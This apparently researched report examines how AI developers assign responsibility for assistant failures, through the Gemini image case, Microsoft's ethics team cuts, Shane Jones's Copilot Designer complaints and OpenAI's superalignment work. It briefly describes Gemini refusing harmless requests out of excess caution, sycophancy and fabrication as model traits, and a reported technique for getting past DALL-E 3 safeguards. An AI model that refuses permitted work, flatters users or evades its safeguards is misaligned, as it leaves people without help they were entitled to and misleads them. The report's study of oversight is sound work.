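# Which team answers when an AI assistant misbehaves: trust-and-safety, responsible-AI, model-behavior and alignment teams inside AI developers

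## The teams that answer for an assistant's behavior

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation and built into a product. The model first learns from a very large body of text. A second stage, post-training, trains it to answer questions, decline some requests and keep to a certain tone. The company then writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that label messages (as self-harm, for instance, or as an attempt to write malware) so that software can block them or staff can review them. A fault can arise in either stage of training, in the system prompt or in the classifiers, and different people tend to look after each.

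Developers divide the work roughly into four functions. Trust-and-safety staff write the rules for users and act against people who break them. Responsible-AI staff review products for harm to people and society, such as bias. Model-behavior staff decide how the assistant should speak and act, and train it accordingly. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. The labels vary between companies, and one team often does parts of two jobs. Trust and safety is the oldest function. Social networks and online marketplaces had such departments long before chatbots, and their work developed around judging what users posted. An assistant complicates that work because the company's own product writes half of the conversation.

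Outsiders know how these teams are organized mostly from press reports, leaked memos, court filings and what the companies choose to publish. Companies tend to publish more about what their teams test than about who can block a release, so outsiders usually have to rely partly on inference to tell which team answers for a given failure.

### What each team sees and what it can change

Policy-enforcement staff see accounts, flagged messages, and patterns across many of both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such team, Safeguards, which writes the usage policy for Claude and runs a set of classifiers. These are versions of Claude that each check for one type of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects what looks like a request for malware, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop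 the reply. Staff can also warn a user or close an account. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows only across many exchanges, so the team also uses software that summarizes individual exchanges and then checks the summaries for account-level misuse.

These tools are fast, since a classifier works in real time and an account ban needs no new model, but they don't change the model itself. To change Claude, Safeguards takes its findings to the fine-tuning teams, who can adjust the system prompt or the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Anthropic describes this step as collaboration and discussion, and does not mention any power for Safeguards to require a change. Before the 2024 US election, for example, Safeguards worked with an outside group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated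 information. The fix Anthropic reports was a banner that sent users to a voting-information service. A team is likely to choose this kind of fix when it controls a model's surroundings but has to ask others to change the model.

Safeguards also tests whether models comply with the usage policy, show political or other bias, or help with weapons or cyberattacks before they are released. When Anthropic was preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, these tests showed that spammers could profit from it, and before the launch the team built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts. Anthropic does not say whether the team could have stopped the launch if it had found no defense.

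Responsible-AI staff work mostly from designs and plans. Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, checked internal projects against the company's published AI principles, according to a *Wired* report that OODA Loop excerpted. The Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has done similar work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* says the council "evaluates" research and projects, and lists the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, as co-chairs. Reviewers can ask for a further test, a narrower feature or a different requirement. These requests have the most influence while the product is still being planned. After release, reviewers have few tools of their own and depend on other people's schedules.

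Some responsible-AI work is research, which can go deeper into a model than a review does, though slowly. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of the work of Iason Gabriel, a staff philosopher. Gabriel has also worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

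Model-behavior staff read sample conversations, compare versions, and decide what a good answer would have been. Then they change the examples and scores used in post-training, edit the system prompt, or revise a document describing the model's intended character, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. These teams can be small. OpenAI's had roughly 14 researchers in 2025, when it joined the larger Post Training team, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News as *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. A system prompt edit can take effect within hours. A new round of post-training takes longer, since the model also has to be tested again for side effects. Either change reaches every user at once, unlike an account ban, and so does any mistake in it.

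Alignment researchers work from test results and, increasingly, from what happens inside the model. Anthropic's alignment team develops training methods and data to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and tests whether it stays honest and harmless under a broad range of circumstances. The team also works on Claude's persona, which elsewhere would be a model-behavior job. Anthropic's research on "persona vectors" is an example of work on a model's internals. A model represents ideas as patterns of activation in its network. By comparing activations, the researchers extracted the patterns that go with traits such as sycophancy or a propensity to make things up. They then showed that these patterns can help keep unwanted traits from emerging in two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Such a tool could in principle warn of a fault before any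 user meets it. But a result on two small open models is far from a check that a commercial release has to pass, and much alignment work first benefits a later model than the one that prompted it.

Security staff and frontier-risk teams also matter in some of the cases. Security staff protect the company's own systems, including the environments in which it tests its models. Frontier-risk teams test models for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's team was called Preparedness until the company divided its work in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

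### What it takes to own a failure

A team *owns* a kind of failure if it has the duty to notice such failures, the authority to hold a release because of them, and the means to get them fixed. For any case, we can therefore ask who could notice the failure, who could hold the release, and who could change the model.

In a large company, noticing a fault, fixing it and holding a release can easily fall to different teams. Suppose an assistant has begun to give overconfident advice about medication. An enforcement analyst may read dozens of these conversations, but the users have broken no rule and the analyst has no say over the next release. The head of the product could hold the release tomorrow, but has no duty to look for this fault and sees a dashboard on which user satisfaction is rising. A post-training researcher could probably reduce the problem within weeks, but hasn't been assigned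 to it. A responsible-AI reviewer raised a similar problem a year ago, about an earlier version. All four would agree that the problem matters, but none of them is responsible for it, so it may go on for months.

The definition leaves some room for a company to divide the three powers, though asking for all of them in one team may seem too strict. One group could notice problems, another could veto releases and a third could make repairs, connected by a clear procedure. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model itself to have the "means to get it fixed", but its request must bind the people who do. If they can put the request at the bottom of a queue, it is only advice. Similarly, for the authority to stop a release, a check that a model must pass before it goes out counts as a launch gate only if a named person or body can refuse the release.

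However, the three powers are hard to combine because they call for different positions in the company. People who sit with the model's builders hear of problems early and can get them fixed quickly and informally, but they answer to managers who want to ship. A central team, separate from the product and serving the whole company, can say no more easily but is more likely to hear of problems late. Neither position is clearly right, which probably explains part of why companies keep moving these teams. Even an owner with all three powers can test for the wrong thing.

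### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google's Gemini app is a good first case because all four functions had some connection to the failure and none was its obvious owner.

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks its inaccurate pictures had gone viral. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that users who asked for historical scenes got people of various ethnicities who did not belong in them, and that white people were often missing. Google stopped the app from generating any pictures of people on February 22.

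A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature used an image model called Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to avoid faults known from earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, since the app has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range makes no sense because the user has named a specific type of person or a historical setting. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

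Both faults came from measures Google had taken to prevent harm. Raghavan does not say what "tuned" means in practice. It could mean further training or hidden instructions that the app added to a user's request, and which one it was affects how quickly anyone could have fixed it. He also doesn't name a team, so the following account of who might have caught the problem is inferred from the tools each type of team has.

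Policy enforcement staff had no violation to act on. A user who asks for a picture of a medieval king has broken no rule, so there was no account to warn, and a classifier that looks for violent or sexual images would have let these images through. The unwanted refusals were even harder for them to notice, because in a count of blocked requests a refusal looks like a working safeguard.

A model-behavior team, or whoever did that job for the feature, was best placed to examine the pictures and could change them most directly. A few dozen test prompts that combined a nationality with a century would very likely have exposed the fault. But if the tuning was meant to widen the range of people shown, the natural test was to ask for doctors, footballers and dog-walkers and check whether the range had widened. Stronger tuning scores better on such a test, so staff can run it faithfully and still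 have no reason to look for pictures with too much variety.

Showing a range of people is also the kind of requirement responsible-AI staff bring to a product, so they should have been well placed to ask where it should stop applying. But Google's reviewers were in some disorder in January 2024, only weeks before the feature came out. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that RESIN lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety. According to OODA Loop's excerpt, a spokesperson told *Wired* that the work would continue in a stronger form but would not give details. I would not assume that the restructuring and the feature's release were connected.

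Raghavan does not mention any review by RESIN, and a feature released at the start of February was probably mostly designed before the reshuffle.

This was also an alignment problem, at least by definition, because users intended one thing and the system did another. In practice, alignment researchers mostly test the underlying model, and Raghavan was careful to describe the Gemini app as a product separate from Google's underlying models. Most of their work would not have covered a fault that someone introduced while fitting an image model into an app.

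The public noticed the failure first. Somebody at Google clearly had the authority to switch the feature off after launch, and used it within the week. It is not documented whether anyone had the duty and the authority to hold the feature back beforehand. A product executive, whom 9to5Google identifies as senior vice president for Search, Assistant, Ads, Maps and related products, answered for the failure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable" (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more thorough evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Since the remedies included better launch processes, Google presumably thought its existing ones were part of the problem.

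A more charitable reading is that this was an ordinary bug in a rushed product, and that a clearer division of responsibility between teams would not have caught it. The public evidence is mainly one account by the company at fault, which is not enough to rule this out. Raghavan also declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

### Where Google put its reviewers afterwards

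In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central trust-and-safety team, where Google was putting more money into testing. He also said the company was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. He did not mention the Gemini pictures from February, so linking them to these changes is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

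Pichai argued that the move would make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. The move brought some of the people who notice problems closer to the people who can change the model. It also left the work divided between DeepMind and trust and safety, and Pichai did not say which could refuse a launch. In October 2024 the Gemini app team also moved into DeepMind, as Pichai (2024) announced to staff in *The AI opportunity*. For a time, the model builders, the app team and much of the responsible-AI staff were in one organization.

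That arrangement lasted less than two years. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). News broke later that month that Google would move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganization to early September. RESIN had been in the same division before its own restructuring, so the move was something of a return for this kind of work.

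Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays the fullest account of the staff's reaction, which comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which saw an internal email and message-board discussions. The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, so one unit at Google did both responsible-AI and frontier-risk work. Members feared that they would no longer know what the Gemini developers were doing and so would be unable to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company replied that many teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

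The staff's fears are predictions, and they come from people with a stake in where their team sits. Google's reply does not address them. Staff worried about being further from the developers, and Google answered that the reviewers would be closer to one another. Its word "inform" also describes an advisory role. The move may matter little if the team keeps its access to unreleased models and some body can still refuse a launch because of the team's findings, but it is not publicly known whether either condition holds. If the fears prove right, Google will have undone what Pichai gave as the reason for the 2024 move.

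Google's alignment researchers seem not to have moved. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, from September 2026, still describes Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as DeepMind safety researchers.

### Team names at three developers

The table shows which team does each job at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's entries come from its own pages, OpenAI's from press reports, and Google's from both. The Next Web reported that OpenAI changed its reporting lines again in 2026, putting its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's safety systems group appears in the alignment row because its former head had worked on both alignment and frontier-risk evaluations. A dash means the table has no team name for that job, though the company may well have people who do it.

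| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement | – | Safeguards; Anthropic, August 2025 | Central trust and safety; Pichai, April 2024 |
| Responsible AI | – | Societal Impacts, with bias tests in Safeguards; Anthropic, 2026 | AI responsibility team, bound for global affairs; Blueprint for Free Speech, 2026 |
| Model behavior | Post Training; Ammon News, 2025 | Alignment, together with the fine-tuning teams; Anthropic, 2026 | – |
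| Alignment | Safety systems, in part; The Next Web, 2026 | Alignment; Anthropic, 2026 | Safety researchers in DeepMind; Cadena 3, September 2026 |
| Frontier risk | Formerly Preparedness, now divided; The Next Web, 2026 | Frontier Red Team, with some tests in Safeguards; Anthropic, 2026 | AI responsibility team; Blueprint for Free Speech, 2026 |

It is hard to tell a team's powers from its name. Anthropic's Safeguards team does much more than enforce rules on users, and the people who shape an assistant's manner work in post-training at OpenAI and partly in alignment at Anthropic. None of the sources for these entries names anyone on these teams who can refuse a release.

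## Microsoft's ethics and society team, cut in 2023

In March 2023, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, one of its responsible-AI teams, and said that staff in the product groups would continue the work. This was nearly a year before the problems with Gemini's images, and it went further than Google's changes, which moved reviewers but kept them together as teams.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central body, wrote principles and rules for the company's AI projects. The ethics and society team sat within the AI organization and helped designers and engineers apply those rules to products. Most of what outsiders know about the team comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. A former employee recalled that people would read the office's principles and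 not know how they applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed.

The team included engineers, designers and philosophers. It used a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined and discussed the harms an AI product might do while they were still developing it. The team published the game as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". Such exercises depend on product groups being willing to take part. Later the team took on a narrower job, looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into products across the company. OpenAI was Microsoft's main commercial bet, and Microsoft had invested $11 billion in it by then.

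The team therefore had a duty to notice problems and some influence over design. The employees who spoke to Platformer did not say it could block a launch.

### From about thirty people to none

The ethics and society team peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. Microsoft transferred most of the others to other parts of the company.

In the meeting, which Platformer has on tape, John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Because of this pressure, he said, much of the team would move. One employee asked him to reconsider, given the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery declined, since the pressure had not changed. He denied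 that he was abolishing the team and said it was "evolving", with more of the effort going into the product teams and the central hub giving up some of its responsibilities.

The people who remained found they were too few to carry out their plans. About five months later, on March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees.

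Montgomery had given two reasons, speed and a better place for the work, and they don't fit together very well. If ethics staff are more useful inside product teams, they are more useful there whether or not the company is in a hurry. Speed is a reason to want fewer people asking for delays. Montgomery may well have meant that a central review takes time and that embedded staff can give advice without holding everyone up, but that arrangement also makes their advice easier to overrule.

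Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who "along with all of us at Microsoft" were accountable for applying its principles. That phrase makes every employee accountable, so it is hard to tell whether anyone in particular is. The company was more specific in a statement to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, saying that the added product-team staff were "dedicated" to the principles and that the office had grown and now helped review sensitive uses. Microsoft gave no figures in either statement and did not say whether any of these people could hold a release.

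Microsoft's claim is plausible but incomplete. The final layoff removed only about seven people, and most of those who had left the team earlier stayed at the company. By Platformer's count, three other groups at Microsoft were still working on AI risks. Microsoft mainly gave up a central group whose members worked together and could compare products. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across its organization when she visited several years earlier. She thought the effort was probably not stable in the long term without the extra central team.

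### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts. Its memo on the results is the best evidence of what the team could and could not do.

The testers found that the tool could copy an artist's style from a prompt containing just the artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. They found the resulting images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They warned that artists would complain, that the public would react badly, and that damage to Microsoft's brand was likely enough to call for a remedy before it happened. They also doubted that many artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data. OpenAI's terms of service had begun to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the team thought ethically suspect when an image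 replicated another person's work.

The memo proposed several mitigations, and Platformer describes two. Microsoft could block prompts that named living artists, or it could build a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Microsoft could make both changes to its own product without touching OpenAI's training data or terms of service. A team inside Microsoft could criticize the model's origins, but it could realistically propose changes only to what Microsoft had built around the model.

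Employees say Microsoft adopted neither measure and launched the tool in a handful of test countries in October anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible-AI team. Both accounts could be true. Microsoft may have made other changes, and in the statement Platformer reported, it doesn't claim to have blocked artists' names or built the marketplace. Microsoft could also be using "launch" to mean a later, wider release. Without a list of the changes, nobody outside the company can say how much influence the memo had.

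On either account, the decision lay with someone else. The test launch came in the same month as the reorganization that left the team with seven people, so the team's small size cannot explain why its advice failed to stop or delay the tool; it already lacked the authority to do so. Closing the team a few months later removed people who noticed problems, but there is no sign that it removed a check that could block a launch.

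### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Nine months after the closure, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft with no responsible-AI post, tried to get the company to act on a similar tool. On his own initiative, he had been testing OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which also powered Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer. He described his efforts in a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024, a year to the day after the ethics and society team ended. The letter, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), includes his earlier letters as attachments, so dated documents record many of the steps he took.

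In December 2023, Jones reported a technique that he said got around DALL-E 3's safeguards and let him make violent images. As he kept testing, he found that Copilot Designer produced harmful images even when the user hadn't asked for them. The prompt "car accident" produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He sent the board committee more than 200 examples, a figure CNN also reported at the time.

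The table lists his reports to each body in order. GeekWire covered the first letters in January 2024, and O'Brien (2024) covered the March letters for the Associated Press in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*.

| Date | Whom Jones told | What came back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | His leadership team, then an internal security desk called Report It Now | The desk closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website | GeekWire, quoting the reply that Jones supplied |
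| December 9 | OpenAI, through its website | No reply, according to Jones; OpenAI says it investigated immediately | GeekWire |
| December 14 | OpenAI's board, in a public letter on LinkedIn | His manager said that Microsoft's legal department demanded its deletion; Jones complied and got no explanation | Jones's letters; GeekWire |
| January 30, 2024 | Two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | A meeting with Senate staff in February | Jones's letters; O'Brien |
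| February 14 | Microsoft colleagues and leaders, in an internal post | More than 70,000 views, but no withdrawal of the product | Jones's letters |
| By March 2024 | The Office of Responsible AI, several times by email | No tracking number; a Copilot Designer leader said the office's reports did not reach the product team | Jones's letters |
| March 6 | The board committee and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency | The FTC confirmed receipt; Microsoft thanked him and pointed to its internal channels | O'Brien |

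Much of this rests on Jones's word, even where a newspaper printed it, but Microsoft confirmed the most important step. The company told GeekWire that it had encouraged Jones to report to OpenAI, since his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback on. The legal department's demand and the claim about the Office of Responsible AI are known only from Jones, who heard the latter from a Copilot Designer leader. A Microsoft spokesperson, however, said that the company had arranged meetings between Jones and its responsible-AI staff, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the whistleblower-support group AIWI.

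Microsoft also said that it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test Jones's concerns before he made them public. But Jones had reported them internally on December 1, and the security desk told him to go to OpenAI. The desk explained that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and his report affected neither. It was probably right about its job, but nobody there forwarded his complaint about the model's images to a more suitable team.

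The Office of Responsible AI should have been the right place to report problems. Jones found that its address for reports forwarded to five employees. He knew of no deadline for a reply and had no way to follow a report through to a fix. He contrasted this with Microsoft's handling of security flaws, which he considered excellent. If the Copilot Designer leader was right that the office did not forward reports, then complaints went to an office that could not change the product and did not reach the people who could. Microsoft had planned in 2022 to move responsibility toward the product teams, which could work only if those teams heard what people reported about their products.

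### A fault that belongs to two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI both rejected the first complaint. Microsoft said Jones's techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products, and OpenAI said the same of its own safety systems. Jones had written on December 14 that the flaw could still be exploited that morning. The public statements don't settle who was right.

Those denials address only the technique for getting around the safeguards, not the complaint about harmless prompts. OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, an October 2023 document on the model's risks and tests, said that an early version sometimes made suggestive images from innocent prompts, especially images of women. This does not prove that the version in Copilot Designer had the same fault. But CNBC reproduced images like those Jones described, according to AIWI, so his examples were probably not flukes.

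OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3 and could change it. Microsoft could filter Copilot Designer's output, add warnings, raise its age rating or withdraw it. Each company could therefore point to changes that only the other could make. When an engineer reports a bad picture and his employer replies that the model belongs to another company, the reply is accurate but doesn't change the product.

Jones's comments to the Associated Press suggest that the reply was also incomplete. He said the "core issue" was in DALL-E, but that people who made pictures through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results, because the two companies put different safeguards on top of the model. OpenAI told GeekWire that ChatGPT and its own DALL-E service for developers had additional protections, including a filter on every generated image. If Jones's comparison is right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem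 by improving its own safeguards, without waiting for a new model. He hadn't published a systematic comparison, so this is the judgment of one well-informed tester.

Microsoft could have done what he asked in any case. He first wanted it to remove Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he asked it to add warnings to the product and change the Android rating from "E for Everyone" to 17 and over. He told the FTC that Microsoft had not made these changes either. In his letter to the board committee, he pointed out that Google had immediately stopped Gemini from generating images of people when its pictures made headlines.

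Copilot Designer stayed on the market. AIWI reports that people who later tried prompts like those Jones had described could no longer get such images, and that Microsoft had blocked specific prompts and could suspend users who kept trying them. AIWI reasonably infers that public scrutiny prompted some of the changes, although Microsoft had also come under pressure over the same tools in January because of explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift. OpenAI eventually met Jones to discuss his findings.

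The ethics and society team had been working on this kind of risk, the harm a supplier's model might do inside a Microsoft product. If the team had still existed, someone at Microsoft would have had a duty to look for such pictures before an engineer found them by himself. Microsoft probably would not have given the team's advice more weight than it did in 2022.

Microsoft still has responsible-AI oversight near the top of the company. According to Microsoft, the leaders of its corporate-responsibility commitments report to Brad Smith, its president and vice chair, who reports to Nadella. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, to which Jones wrote, has responsible AI in its charter. Microsoft also created a senior post for the work, and in September 2024 it listed Natasha Crampton as Chief Responsible AI Officer. These arrangements show who hears about AI risks at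 the top, but not who can hold back a particular product or how a complaint now gets from the central office to the people who build it.

### How typical the case is

Interviews with people who do this work elsewhere suggest that the ethics and society team's troubles were common. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample is therefore small, skewed toward people willing to talk, and drawn mainly from ethics staff.

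Most interviewees found product teams friendly but lacked authority themselves. Product managers controlled the time and money, and advice that might delay a launch was often not followed. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. The study also cites a survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. Microsoft's handling of the Bing Image Creator memo fits the same pattern.

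The Microsoft memo framed the harm to artists partly as a risk to Microsoft's brand. Similarly, an interviewee called Kate told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is a sensible way to argue when you cannot give orders, but a manager can accept the argument and still decide that a fast launch is worth the risk to the brand.

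Reorganizations were another common complaint in the study. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get things done, and each reorganization broke some of those relationships. One intern's team had three bosses in three months. The interviews offer some support for Montgomery's plan, because ethics staff reported their best results when they got involved early in a product's design, which is easier for people on the product team. But the study found that companies judged individuals by launches and by targets such as revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff inside a product team would probably feel the same pressure.

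The study found that the personal risk fell on whoever spoke up. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch and saw no protection for himself. Jones had to delete a public letter, but he kept his job and, according to AIWI, still works at Microsoft.

These interviews date from before the ethics and society team closed or shortly after, and company practice has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, responsible-AI work tended to depend on individual enthusiasts, and companies often tested for bias only after a public incident. Studies since 2023 describe specialist posts, regular testing and, at some companies,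 internal databases of user-reported failures. Some staff are now assessed partly on the quality of their documentation.

This gives some support to Microsoft's argument that responsible-AI work can grow while a particular team disappears. But the same review found that practitioners often still lack training and organizational support, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though they report these shortcomings plainly. A company could have all the new posts and procedures that Deng and colleagues describe and still have an inbox like the one Jones wrote to. The review also relies largely on what people say about their own work. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

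The Copilot Designer complaint is less typical in one respect, because Jones's managers sent him to another company. He had no colleagues there to persuade and no more standing than a member of the public filling in a form. When a product team told the ethics staff interviewed in 2023 that a problem was somebody else's, the people who understood the model were usually on that same team, so the ethics staff could go back and try to persuade them.

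## OpenAI's superalignment team, dissolved in 2024

OpenAI trained the models behind Microsoft's image tools, so it had no supplier to send complaints to and divided safety work among its own teams. By December 2023 it had three, which The Decoder described roughly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness assessed new ones for catastrophic risks, and Superalignment tried to anticipate threats from AI more capable than people.

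In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the head of Preparedness divided the work differently, by who causes the harm. Safety Systems worried about bad people misusing OpenAI's systems, and Superalignment about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Under this division, a chatbot that misled its own user in 2023 would be Superalignment's responsibility, though it would fall to Safety Systems if dangers were sorted by date.

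### The four-year goal and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They believed superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade. Current training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and Sutskever and Leike expected that people could not reliably judge the work of a superintelligent system. They wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning such systems within four years.

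The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Before anyone could trust that system, the team needed ways to train it on tasks that people can't easily check, and to search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. The team also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether its methods detected the misalignment.

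Superalignment research wasn't tied to a product, so in an ordinary budget round it would have competed for chips with projects that were. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company got more chips. A source in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), an investigation for *Fortune*, said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the first schedule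 would give the team 20 units a year and the second would give it five. Once the company had 400 units, five would be little more than 1% of the total.

OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count their computing use toward the promise too.

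The promise became broader a year later. Five US senators asked about it in a letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a post the next day (NDTV).

| Date | Who | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI, announcing the team | 20% of the compute secured to date, over four years | Superintelligence alignment |
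| July 2024 | The senators, asking whether OpenAI would keep its promise | 20% of its computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| July 31, 2024 | Kwon, replying | 20% of its computing resources, over multiple years | Safety-related research |
| August 1, 2024 | Altman, on X | At least 20% of the computing resources | Safety efforts across the entire company |

The senators had themselves loosened the wording in their question, so OpenAI could answer it without mentioning superintelligence. Altman's version began with "as we said last july", but it would let OpenAI count safety work on ChatGPT toward the 20%. In July 2023, the company had described that work as separate from the new team's.

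### A weak model supervising a strong one

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published the team's main experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI system smarter than themselves. Since no such system existed, they had a small model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for people.

They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained the large model separately on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the imperfect labels had closed:

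*Performance gap recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − small model)*

For example, suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large one gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap between the two scores.

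In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. When the researchers changed the training to encourage confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

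The method did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, and encouraging confidence did not help there. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so this task was the closest to OpenAI's product.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the comparison. Their large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level answers to tasks like these, while a superhuman system may have no examples at its own level to learn from. Such a system might also copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, found that the strong model's results depend heavily on how accurate and well calibrated its supervisor is, and that too much training on weak labels makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors.

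OpenAI released the code and offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

### The refused requests for computing power

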